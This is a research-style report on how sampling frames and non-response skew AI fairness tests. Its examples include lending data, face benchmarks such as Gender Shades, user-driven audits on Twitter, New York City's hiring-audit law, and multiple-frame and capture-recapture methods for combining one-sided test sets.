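Bail may be an unusually favourable case, because outcomes were missing for only 27 percent of the New York defendants, compared with 55 percent of the Australian applicants and 59 percent of the German ones. Judges also disagree with one another, so some defendants are released while others with similar records are detained. A bank that applies one scorecard with a fixed cutoff has no repayment data on applicants who score below it.

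The missing outcomes caused other problems even in New York. The same economists reported in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024) that an algorithm designed to remove discrimination and correct for the missing outcomes had a mean squared error 12.1 percent lower than a conventional one. In lending, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) used artificial loan data with every outcome available and found a bigger effect on overall performance. A scorecard's error score, where lower is better, was about 0.014 on accepted clients and about 0.21 on new applications. Both results concern accuracy rather than the fairness gap.

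Correcting a system on the accepted cases may also leave it unfair to everyone else. Kallus and Zhou called this "residual unfairness" in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018). Even if a developer adjusts a lending system until its error rates match for men and women in the repayment records, the rates may still differ among all applicants.

### What a group-by-group comparison assumes

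Most fairness tests compare a system's results group by group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that such comparisons may be invalid when the test data are a selected sample, unless the tester states how the selection worked.

They considered the best possible predictor for each group and asked whether it would still be right for the whole population after learning only from selected cases. The answer depends on what determined the selection:

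- If only the information that the predictor uses, or only group membership, determined it, the risk estimates remain correct for everyone.
- If only the outcome determined it, the estimates become too high or too low, though people with equal scores still have equal risk whatever their group.
- If the outcome determined it together with group membership or other characteristics, equal scores may stand for different risks in different groups.

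An advocacy group that collects its members' wrongful refusals is selecting examples by outcome, group membership and the system's decision. A bank that lends strictly according to recorded details is closer to the harmless case, although its data still has no outcomes for people it would never accept. A tester usually can't tell from the data alone which kind of selection occurred.

Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a representative test set would not necessarily settle whether a system is fair. Suppose a lending system misclassifies 2 percent of applicants with long credit histories and 14 percent of those with short ones, regardless of sex. If a quarter of the men and half of the women have short histories, the error rate is 5 percent for men and 8 percent for women. A perfectly representative sample would show that three-point gap, although the system is equally accurate for men and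 women with similar histories. The tester would still have to explain the gap, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it was unfair.

### Faces that the benchmarks lacked

The best-known case of a skewed test set in AI concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two public *benchmarks*, the shared test sets researchers use to compare systems. They classified the faces by skin type, using a dermatologists' scale. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2 percent of the other, Adience.

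"Gender Shades" introduced a new test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, made from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries for a better balance of gender and skin type. It used these photographs to test commercial gender classification systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

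The average error rate on a skewed benchmark can hide such a difference. If a system is wrong about 1 percent of lighter-skinned faces and 20 percent of darker-skinned ones, its overall error rate is 3.6 percent on a set with Adience's proportions (0.862 × 1 + 0.138 × 20) and 10.5 percent on an evenly divided set.

The earlier benchmarks did include darker-skinned people, at about one face in five in IJB-A and one in seven in Adience. Someone who had calculated separate error rates could have seen a large difference, though less precisely. The sampling frame and the habit of reporting one average therefore both helped to hide it. The new set also had a narrow frame, since members of parliament are adults who sit for official portraits, and few are very young or very poor. That doesn't weaken the main finding, because the systems failed on real people in fairly good photographs.

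The three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini retested them on the same photographs and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not included, and found error rates for darker-skinned women as high as 31 percent. According to Communications of the ACM, this pattern doesn't prove that the first audit caused the improvements. It does suggest that companies fixed what outsiders had measured. The companies also knew about the test set by then, so better scores on it were weaker evidence about other faces than the original failures had been.

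The gaps in newer test sets are documented more openly. Sony AI published its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark in Nature in 2025. The benchmark contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 paid, consenting participants, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Sony's researchers compared the benchmark with 27 existing datasets and judged it better on diversity and consent, though Nature Asia (2025) reports that they found it difficult and expensive to build.

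Requiring consent and payment created a new sampling frame. Four outside companies recruited the participants, who had to be adults, have a digital camera or phone, and answer two of three English questions correctly within two attempts. Residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington and mainland China could not take part, presumably because of local laws on personal data. The finished set has too few older people and too few people with lighter skin, the reverse of the skin-tone imbalance in the 2018 benchmarks.

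Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. If it had succeeded, each group would have had about 40 people. Even if those people had been chosen at random, the measured failure rate for a system that fails on 10 percent of people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Balance on these three characteristics also doesn't guarantee balance on others, such as income or disability. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who said that only random sampling lets a researcher argue "from representativeness which has been tested, to representativeness where no test is possible". Sony's benchmark can reveal many failures, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate for any country's population. Readers can at least learn from its datasheet who could not take part.

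Official tests of face recognition use much larger collections. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs an ongoing evaluation of these systems. Its 2019 study of differences between demographic groups used about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, taken from police mugshots and from visa, immigration and border records. No volunteer project could match that size, but the collection includes people because they were arrested or dealt with the immigration authorities. It is better suited to testing border software than software that unlocks phones.

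### How benchmark makers choose their items

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, provide the broadest evidence on how researchers select test items. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. One of 29 experts reviewed each of the 445.

| How the makers chose items | At least in part | As the only method |
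|---|---|---|
| Convenience: data that were easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Targeted: items picked to cover a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: items that met stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random: items drawn by chance from a defined range | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3 percent combines the 12.3 percent that relied on convenience alone with the 27.0 percent that used it alongside another method. Also, 42.6 percent reused at least some material from an existing benchmark. Gaps in the older benchmark then carry over to the new one, just as the Digest inherited the gaps in its directories. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

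Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam doesn't predict how well the model handles harder numbers. The cause is the reuse of material that other people made for another purpose, as with the lists the Digest used in 1936.

However, most of these benchmarks measure ability. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5 percent, and only 8.1 percent dealt with alignment, such as whether a model's answers are harmless. The share of fairness tests that use only random sampling could therefore be higher or lower than 7 percent.

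The comparison is also unfair to the makers of ability tests in one respect. No list of all possible reasoning problems exists, so nobody can draw a random sample from one, and deliberately covering a range of problems is a sensible alternative. A bank does have a list of everyone who applied and could draw cases from it at random, although it would still lack outcomes for the people it refused. The review does establish that random selection is rare among researchers who build tests for a living, so a stakeholder who copies their habits won't learn to select cases at random.

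### Measured gaps and plausible ones

The strongest evidence that the sampling frame problem of 1936 recurs in AI comes from lending. The Australian and German banks lacked repayment data for more than half of their applicants, a larger share than the estimated 37 percent of American voters who had neither a car nor a telephone. The face benchmarks were also measurably skewed, though they mostly underrepresented people rather than excluding them entirely. How much such gaps distort a fairness result varies with the setting, and the New York study is a reason not to assume that the effect is always large.

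A test set drawn from a developer's user records or an advocacy group's membership list plausibly excludes some people, but no comparable measurement exists. User records lose people who abandon the product, and membership lists omit people who never join. These omissions cause an error in the fairness gap only if the missing people also fare differently from those included, by an amount that differs between the groups being compared. The same holds for people nobody recognises as stakeholders, who are especially hard to count because a researcher would need a list of everyone the system affects.

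None of these studies compares test sets that different stakeholders built for the same system. *Gender Shades* comes closest, but it compared only the make-up of the older benchmarks with that of its new one, and reported the companies' error rates only on the new one. For a direct comparison, researchers could have a bank and a borrowers' group each build a test for the same lending system, then compare the results on both with those on a random sample of applicants. The bank would have to lend to some of the people it normally refuses to find out whether they repay.

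## Who fails to come forward when fairness tests depend on volunteers?

A fairness test set that relies on volunteers for its examples could be skewed even if the tester had a complete list of everyone the AI system had judged. The Digest sent ballots to about ten million people, and roughly three quarters of them never replied. Similarly, people affected by an AI system may never report their cases, and companies may never publish their test results.

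### What has to happen before somebody reports a failure

A person who received a Digest ballot only had to mark it and post it, but someone misjudged by an AI system must first find out that a system was involved. O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*, reported that job candidates rarely know when a tool has rejected their résumé. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, made a similar point in a statement that the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. A person who does know must then suspect a mistake, find somewhere to report it, and think the report worth the time and the risk.

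People drop out at each of these steps, and the losses multiply. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 1,000 people in each of two groups. If 30 percent of the first group learn that software made the decision, half of those suspect a mistake, and one in five of those reports it, the group files 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 30 reports. If only 10 percent of the second group learn about the software and the other rates are the same, that group files 10. A tester who counted reports would think that the program had failed the first group three times as often.

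There is some evidence that the people most at risk from unfair algorithms are often unaware of the problem. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), a research survey, describes a study of people from marginalised groups, most of whom did not know that algorithms could be unfair, although they had experienced discrimination in their daily lives. A later review, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), cites research in which racial minorities were more sceptical than other people of claims that algorithms are neutral. Both findings can be true, because people can distrust algorithms in general without realising that one has just turned them down.

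Testers still have a good reason to ask for volunteers. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), everyday users often quickly detect serious problems that expert testers have missed. Experts may lack the cultural knowledge or personal experience to recognise a harm or know where to look for it. If volunteers find failures because of what they have lived through, a missing group affects which kinds of failure are found as well as how many.

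### Who joined four audits on Twitter

In a *user-driven audit*, ordinary users test a system and compare what they find, usually on social media. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) counted who took part in four of these audits. They searched Twitter by keyword and trained a program to remove irrelevant results, which left 17,984 tweets. They sorted 1,800 of these by hand according to what each contributed, and trained a second program to sort the rest.

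The first case was Twitter's photo-cropping software, which seemed to favour lighter-skinned faces. The second was ImageNet Roulette, an art project that put labels, often offensive ones, on people's pictures. The third was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old European paintings and tended to make everyone look white. The fourth was the Apple Card, a credit card whose customers complained that it gave men higher limits than their wives.

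| Case | People who tweeted | Tweeted more than once | Tweets offering evidence | Experts among the ten most active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 10,160 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 7 |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,286 | 13.7% | 52.4% | 6 |
| Portrait AI | 1,226 | 10.3% | 72.5% | 1 |
| Apple Card | 1,687 | 12.7% | 3.7% | 4 |

Most participants posted a single tweet. A few accounts posted far more, and in two of the four cases most of these belonged to people with a research or technical background. In the Apple Card case, the ten accounts that drew the most likes and retweets all had more than 1,000 followers. These counts cover only participants' expertise and popularity, so they can't show whether the groups most likely to be harmed by a system were well represented.

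The closest figure to a response rate comes from Portrait AI. People had installed its Android version more than a million times, and 1,226 people tweeted about the problem or posted a portrait that showed it, or roughly one person for every 800 installations. The comparison is loose, since some people used the website or an iPhone and many posted their portraits without meaning to test anything. Even so, a response rate anywhere near this would be far below the Digest's 24 percent.

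The Apple Card complaints began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar differences. Of the 2,408 tweets in this case, only about 90 offered evidence. Most of the rest shared news articles and other people's findings.

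The complaints prompted New York's financial regulator to investigate the bank behind the card. The regulator could examine applications from people who had never complained, and about a year and a half later it reported finding no illegal discrimination against women. A journalist at TechCrunch objected that its methods fell far short of modern auditing standards. The tweets showed that some couples received very different limits, but not how women fared in general. They also came mainly from people who could compare limits with a spouse. A single woman with an unfairly low limit had no spouse's limit to compare it with, so she had less reason to suspect anything.

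Anyone could test the cropping software, whether or not it had harmed them. Many users uploaded a tall picture with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the software appeared to crop to McConnell whichever end he was at. But a person who tried another pair of faces and saw nothing odd had less reason to post the result, so a collection of tweets about these tests would overstate how often the software favoured white faces.

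Twitter removed the software in 2021, then published the code and held a *bias bounty*, a competition to find ways a system treats groups unfairly. The entries were findings that a problem existed. To enter, people had to be able to work with the code or have help from someone who could.

Li and colleagues deliberately picked well-known cases, and at least three of the four led to some change or official action, so their study can't show how often user-driven audits succeed. Their criteria would have excluded complaints that attracted no attention, even though the people who made them did come forward.

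None of these figures directly shows how participants' identities affected what they reported. Li and colleagues cite earlier interviews, diary studies and workshops in which users' own experience of social bias strongly guided where they looked for it in a system. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) suggests that such audits work best when people with varied experiences discuss what they find. An audit whose participants are mostly technical professionals will therefore probably miss some problems, but neither finding shows how many.

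### Complaints can exaggerate a failure or hide it

The number of reports from a group is the number of people in it, times the system's failure rate for them, times the share of failures that they report. For two groups of equal size:

ratio of reports = ratio of failure rates × ratio of reporting rates

Suppose a lending system wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 creditworthy homeowners and 200 of 1,000 creditworthy tenants. If 40 percent of the refused homeowners complain but only 5 percent of the refused tenants do, the lender receives 40 complaints from homeowners and 10 from tenants. The lender therefore receives four times as many complaints from homeowners, even though the system wrongly refuses tenants twice as often.

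Different reporting rates can produce the opposite error. If a campaign persuades most of the refused tenants to complain while homeowners stay silent, the gap will look much larger than it is. Motivated complainants can make a failure look common or one-sided, while a serious failure can go almost unnoticed if the people it affects have little time, internet access or trust in institutions. A tester who knows only the number of complaints can't tell which has happened.

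Complaints also tend to miss errors in people's favour. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* describes an online experiment on what makes people see an algorithm's decision as fair. The paper says that users' fairness ratings may have an "outcome favorability" bias, meaning people judge a decision partly by whether it favoured them. Someone who gets a loan they can't repay is unlikely to complain about being approved. If a lender wrongly approves men more often than women, complaints alone would probably never reveal it.

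Paying people to take part doesn't fully solve the problem. Developers often pay *crowdworkers*, people who do small online tasks, to rate an AI system's answers for safety or helpfulness. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) separates two sources of error in these ratings, which correspond closely to those of 1936. The first is a fault in the sampling frame, because crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the public. The second is missing ratings, because some crowdworkers decline to rate disturbing material, abandon the task or fail an attention check. If the people who find an answer most upsetting are also the most likely to stop rating, the system will look safer than it is.

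Common statistical methods for combining human ratings with a model's predictions assume that ratings go missing purely by chance. When Guerdan and colleagues simulated ratings that went missing for other reasons, the confidence intervals from these methods contained the true value far less often than they should have.

### What happens when rejected answers are easier to find

A company that reviews its AI system's conversations may look mainly at those that users complained about. Kawano and colleagues simulated this in September 2026 with PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. At each turn of a conversation, participants rated several answers and chose one. The chosen answers averaged 81.7, and the rejected ones 54.1.

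Because the researchers had every rating, they could hide some and see what errors resulted. They drew samples in which a chosen answer was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then calculated average satisfaction as though the sample were random. They repeated this 100 times.

The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average much less than 95 percent of the time. The published settings allow an estimate of its size. They imply that participants chose about 40 percent of the answers:

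- true average: 0.4 × 81.7 + 0.6 × 54.1 = 65.1
- chosen answers as a share of the biased sample: (0.4 × 0.54) / (0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6) = 26 percent
- average in the biased sample: 0.26 × 81.7 + 0.74 × 54.1 = 61.3

The biased sample understates users' satisfaction by nearly four points, whatever its size, even though selection was only weakly related to the ratings. When the sample held 5 percent of the answers, the correlation between selection and ratings in Meng's identity was about 0.03, a third as strong as in the Digest poll.

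A larger sample makes the confidence intervals worse. Kawano and colleagues divided the answers into 63 categories by model and type of conversation. In properly random samples, the typical error for one category was 2.5 points when they used a tenth of the answers, and 1.7 points when they used a fifth. With a constant error of nearly four points on top, a 95 percent interval would contain the truth roughly 70 percent of the time in the smaller sample and 40 percent in the larger. (These two percentages are rough estimates from the published errors, not results of the simulation.)

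The researchers had a language model predict each participant's ratings, but this was little help in detecting that preferred answers were missing. The predictions barely distinguished the answers people chose from the ones they rejected, with a gap of only about 5 points, compared with 28 in the real ratings.

The researchers chose the strength of the selection to match the bias of a typical opt-in online survey panel. The simulation therefore shows how selection of that strength would affect an average, but not how strong selection is in real complaint systems. It also measured satisfaction rather than a fairness gap between two groups. Much of the error in such a gap would cancel if both groups were equally ready to complain.

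### New York City's law on hiring tools

Organisations can also fail to come forward, even when the law requires it. In 2021 New York City passed a law on automated hiring that the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the first in the nation. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool (Hoodline, 2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

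The main result of each audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 20 percent of men and 17 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 17 / 20 = 0.85. The law requires these ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but sets no passing value. Like loan approval rates, these ratios avoid the problem of selective labels.

The auditor must be independent, but the data normally come from the employers who use the tool or the company that sells it. The department's rules call for historical data on real candidates and allow several employers to pool theirs. Auditors may use other test data if there are too few records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law doesn't stop an employer from leaving out some of the history, such as a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice. The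 paper also notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The rules let an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Suppose 5,000 people apply, 80 of them Native American women, and the tool selects 4 of the 80, or 5 percent. If the most successful group has a selection rate of 20 percent, the women's impact ratio would be 0.25. The auditor could leave this figure out because the women make up only 1.6 percent of applicants. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the ratio.

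Many candidates also drop out of the calculation because they decline to state their race or sex on an application, and the auditor is not allowed to guess. The summary must include the number of people excluded for this reason. If candidates who expect discrimination are more likely to leave these questions blank, the audit misses some of the people whose results matter most. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups among the law's difficulties. Their company, Eticas, sells software for these audits.

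A larger problem is that few employers publish an audit. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may use no automated tool, and others may have decided that their tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. The law leaves that judgment largely to the employer, and outsiders can't check it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because the lack of an audit proves neither compliance nor violation.

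For the same reason, nobody can calculate a response rate. The 18 audits would be a response rate of 60 percent if 30 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 6 percent if 300 did.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The published audits would look the same in either case, so they are poor evidence of how fair hiring tools are across the city.

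### Official reviews of the law

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance. (One company may account for several instances, so this isn't a share of the 32.)

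The Comptroller found that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Enforcement that relies on complaints is unlikely to catch these violations, because applicants who don't know about a tool won't come forward to complain about it.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, stressed enforcing existing laws on AI in autumn 2026, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In a warning to clients that November, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale noted that the department had gained money, staff and a research division, and advised companies to list their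 automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Stronger enforcement could lead to more published audits, but the department would still need a way to find employers that use these tools without disclosing it. The city has a similar difficulty with its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which criticised the city for relying on those agencies to report which AI tools they use.

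### Publishing only the best score

An organisation can also run many tests and publish only the most favourable result. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranked AI models on general ability rather than fairness. Visitors compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one, and these votes determined the ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies could test several versions of a model privately and choose which score to make public. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

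Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates performance even if every score is reported honestly. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. When the versions really differ, the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck.

The same arithmetic applies to a fairness gap. Suppose a lender's true gap is three points, and it pays for five tests whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The smallest of the five measured gaps will average about 1.3 points, less than half the true gap, even if every test uses a perfectly random sample of applicants. If the lender publishes just that result, a reader can detect the selection only by learning how many tests the lender ran.

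### Where the comparison with 1936 breaks down

The Literary Digest's reputation depended on naming the winner, whichever candidate won, so an error in either direction would have hurt it. A stakeholder in a fairness test, however, may benefit from a wrong result. A lender benefits if its fairness gap looks small, and a group campaigning against the lender may benefit if the gap looks large. The lender can influence who comes forward by making a complaint form hard to find, for example, and the group can do so by advertising for victims.

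A stake in the result also changes what readers can infer when nothing is reported. An unreturned Digest ballot revealed almost nothing about the person who had received it, although Roosevelt's supporters were less likely to reply. But if a company that would gain from a good result has run a test and published nothing, the result was probably disappointing. Outsiders can infer this only if they know the test took place, and in New York they often don't even know whether the employer uses a tool.

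The Digest also knew how many ballots it had mailed, so before the election its editors could have calculated the lowest and highest possible support for Roosevelt on their list. Of about ten million people, 972,897 said they would vote for him, and some 7.6 million didn't answer. His share of the list could have been anything from 10 percent, if none of the people who didn't answer supported him, to 86 percent, if all of them did. That range is far too wide for a forecast, but it shows how much the Digest's confident result depended on people who had not replied.

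Most collections of complaints can't give even a range for the share of people who were wronged. Suppose an advocacy group writes to all 2,000 of its members who applied for loans, 240 reply, and 60 of them show that a lender wrongly refused them. The group can say that between 3 percent and 91 percent of these members were wrongly refused. If it had gathered the same 60 cases through a public web form, it could say only that there were at least 60, because it wouldn't know how many applicants had seen the form and closed the page.

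## Do several one-sided test sets correct one another?

The obvious remedy for a one-sided test set is to add another built by the other side. A lender has records of the people it lent to, and a borrowers' group hears from people the lender refused. If each party covers people the others miss, their tests together might cover everyone.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) argues for pooling results in audits of language models. Hospitals, employers and civil-society organisations each hold a small set of suitable test cases that may be unrepresentative. By pooling their results, they get a larger and more varied test than any of them could build alone, and they share the cost of running it.

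The argument works only if every relevant group is in at least one party's sampling frame. Otherwise, the people whom every party missed remain a coverage gap in the combined test.

The Literary Digest also combined several lists, but the lists overlapped because a household that could afford a car could often afford a telephone too. People missing from one list were therefore likely to be missing from another, and people who were on none of the lists mostly voted for Roosevelt.

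### A lender with three groups of applicants

In this invented example, a lender's applicants are 70 percent group A, 20 percent group B and 10 percent group C. Its AI system is wrong about 5 percent of applicants in group A, 10 percent in group B and 30 percent in group C. The true overall error rate is 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 8.5 percent. The largest fairness gap, the difference in error rates between A and C, is 25 percentage points.

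The lender tests 10,000 cases, 85 percent from A and 15 percent from B. An advocacy group tests 1,000, half from A and half from B. Neither tests any cases from C. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each party's cases are typical of the groups they come from.

| Test | Cases | Measured error rate | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10,000 | 5.75% | 5 points |
| Advocacy group | 1,000 | 7.5% | 5 points |
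| Both together | 11,000 | 5.9% | 5 points |
| Both, plus 100 random cases from C | 11,100 | 6.1% | 25 points |
| Truth for all applicants | – | 8.5% | 25 points |

The two parties report different overall error rates, and the true rate is higher than both. The pooled figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points but is 2.6 points too low. Counting A and B in their true proportions would raise it only to 6.1 percent, which is the correct rate for the 90 percent of applicants in those two groups.

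Suppose somebody draws 100 cases at random from the applicants in group C, and the system gets 30 of them wrong. The margin of error is about nine points, so C's error rate is probably between 21 and 39 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that C fares far worse than A, whose error rate is 5 percent. These 100 cases increase the size of the combined test by less than 1 percent and reveal a gap five times as large as the one the parties had measured.

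The pooled error rate hardly changes, because 100 cases are less than 1 percent of 11,100. To get the overall rate right, the tester has to weight each group by its share of applicants. That gives 8.5 percent, with a margin of error of about one point.

Lohr (2021), in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, describes a real survey in which a small extra sample had a similar effect. The 1997 National Survey of America's Families estimated the share of children living in households below twice the poverty threshold. Calling random telephone numbers was cheap, but about 20 percent of families in poverty had no telephone, so the designers also sent interviewers to homes to find households without one. These households made up only 1,488 of the 44,461 in the survey. The telephone sample alone gave an estimate of 38.6 percent, and the full sample gave 42.2 percent.

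Lohr also checked whether the home visits could have been replaced by predicting the incomes of households without telephones from the answers of households with them. A prediction based on race put 30.5 percent of the children in the home-visit sample below the income limit. Adding whether the child lived with a single parent raised this to 51.9 percent. The interviewers had found that 93.4 percent were below the limit. No calculation on the telephone sample could show how strongly the lack of a telephone was linked to poverty.

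### Combining lists without counting anyone twice

Statisticians call a survey that draws on several overlapping lists a *multiple-frame survey*. H. O. Hartley worked out the theory in 1962 with farms in mind. Sampling areas of land can reach every farm, but it is expensive. Sampling from a list of farm operators is cheaper, but the list is incomplete. Hartley showed that using both could give the same precision as the area sample alone at a much lower cost.

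The main difficulty is that a farm on both lists has two chances of being chosen. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, explains Hartley's solution, which divides the population into those on list 1 only, those on list 2 only and those on both. Each sample gives its own estimate for the people on both lists, and the statistician takes a weighted average of the two:

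total = (list 1 only) + α × (both, from sample 1) + (1 − α) × (both, from sample 2) + (list 2 only)

The number α is usually between 0 and 1. Suppose an employer and a trade union each draw a random sample from their own list of job applicants, to estimate how many people a screening program wrongly rejected. The employer's sample points to 200 people who are only on its list and 60 who are on both. The union's sample points to 80 on both lists and 40 only on its own. Adding all four figures gives 380, but this counts the people on both lists twice. With α set at one half, the total is 200 + 30 + 40 + 40 = 310. (Hartley chose the value of α that makes the random error as small as possible.)

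The parties only need to know whether each person they sampled could also have been sampled from the other list. They don't need to match names across lists, and they can exchange totals instead of personal records, which would suit organisations that can't share confidential files. But even this simple question can get false answers. In the families survey, some people denied having a telephone because they thought the interviewer wanted to borrow it.

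The overlap is also a useful check. In the example, the figures of 60 and 80 both estimate how many people on both lists were wrongly rejected. If they differ by more than chance would explain, there is a problem with how at least one party chose or judged its cases. But agreement doesn't prove the figures are right, because both parties may err in the same direction. Lohr warns that combining two sources in that case can reinforce the error.

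A stakeholder test set usually fails the requirements of this theory in two ways. Each sample has to accurately represent the list it came from, which random selection can achieve but handpicking cannot. The lists together also have to include the whole target population. Hartley's formula only covers people on the first list, the second list or both, so it leaves anyone on neither list out of the total, however carefully the parties handle the overlap.

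Lohr suggests adding a complete frame, such as a sample of areas, if one is available and affordable. If not, it may be better to limit the claim to people on the lists. Even the families survey had a gap of this kind, because its designers saved money by skipping home visits in neighbourhoods where few households seemed to lack a telephone. Later checks suggested that more households lacked one than they had expected.

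### Estimating what nobody has found

Researchers may be able to estimate how many failures everybody has missed by adapting *capture–recapture*, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. The ecologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. The larger the share of marked animals in the second batch, the smaller the population is likely to be.

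Suppose one party finds 40 kinds of failure in an AI system and another finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The second party has found 12 of the first party's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the kinds that exist, then its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The parties have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 kinds between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

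Now suppose that both parties look in the same places and have 24 kinds in common. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they have found 46 kinds, so only four seem to remain.

The calculation assumes *independence*, meaning that the second party is as likely to find a failure the first party missed as one it found. This assumption fails when both parties look in the same places. For example, there may be 100 kinds of failure, of which 50 affect people whom both parties know and 50 affect people whom neither knows. If one party finds 80 percent of the first 50 and the other finds 60 percent, independently of each other, they find 40 and 30 kinds and share 24. The calculation then gives an estimate of 50, which is correct for the part of the system they examined but omits the other 50 kinds. A large overlap could therefore mean simply that the parties have the same contacts, rather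 than that they have nearly finished.

The estimate can also be too high. If the parties specialise in different kinds of failure and share only four, it rises to 300.

Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known numbers of defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reports that researchers at Bell Labs were the first to apply it to inspections of software requirements and designs, but they didn't know how many defects existed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections at a NASA centre, where six to eight software professionals had separately read each requirements document. Each document contained a known number of defects, between 15 and 29. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from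 each document's readers and compared several formulas' estimates with the true number.

The estimates were generally too low, and Briand and colleagues considered them too inaccurate to use with fewer than four inspectors. For teams of three, one of the better formulas was typically 27 percent too low. The inspectors hadn't worked together or specialised, so collusion doesn't explain the result. A more likely reason is that some defects are easier to spot than others, which makes the inspectors' lists overlap more than they would if every defect were equally hard to find. Failures of an AI system surely vary in the same way, and having only two stakeholders would fall short of the four-inspector minimum.

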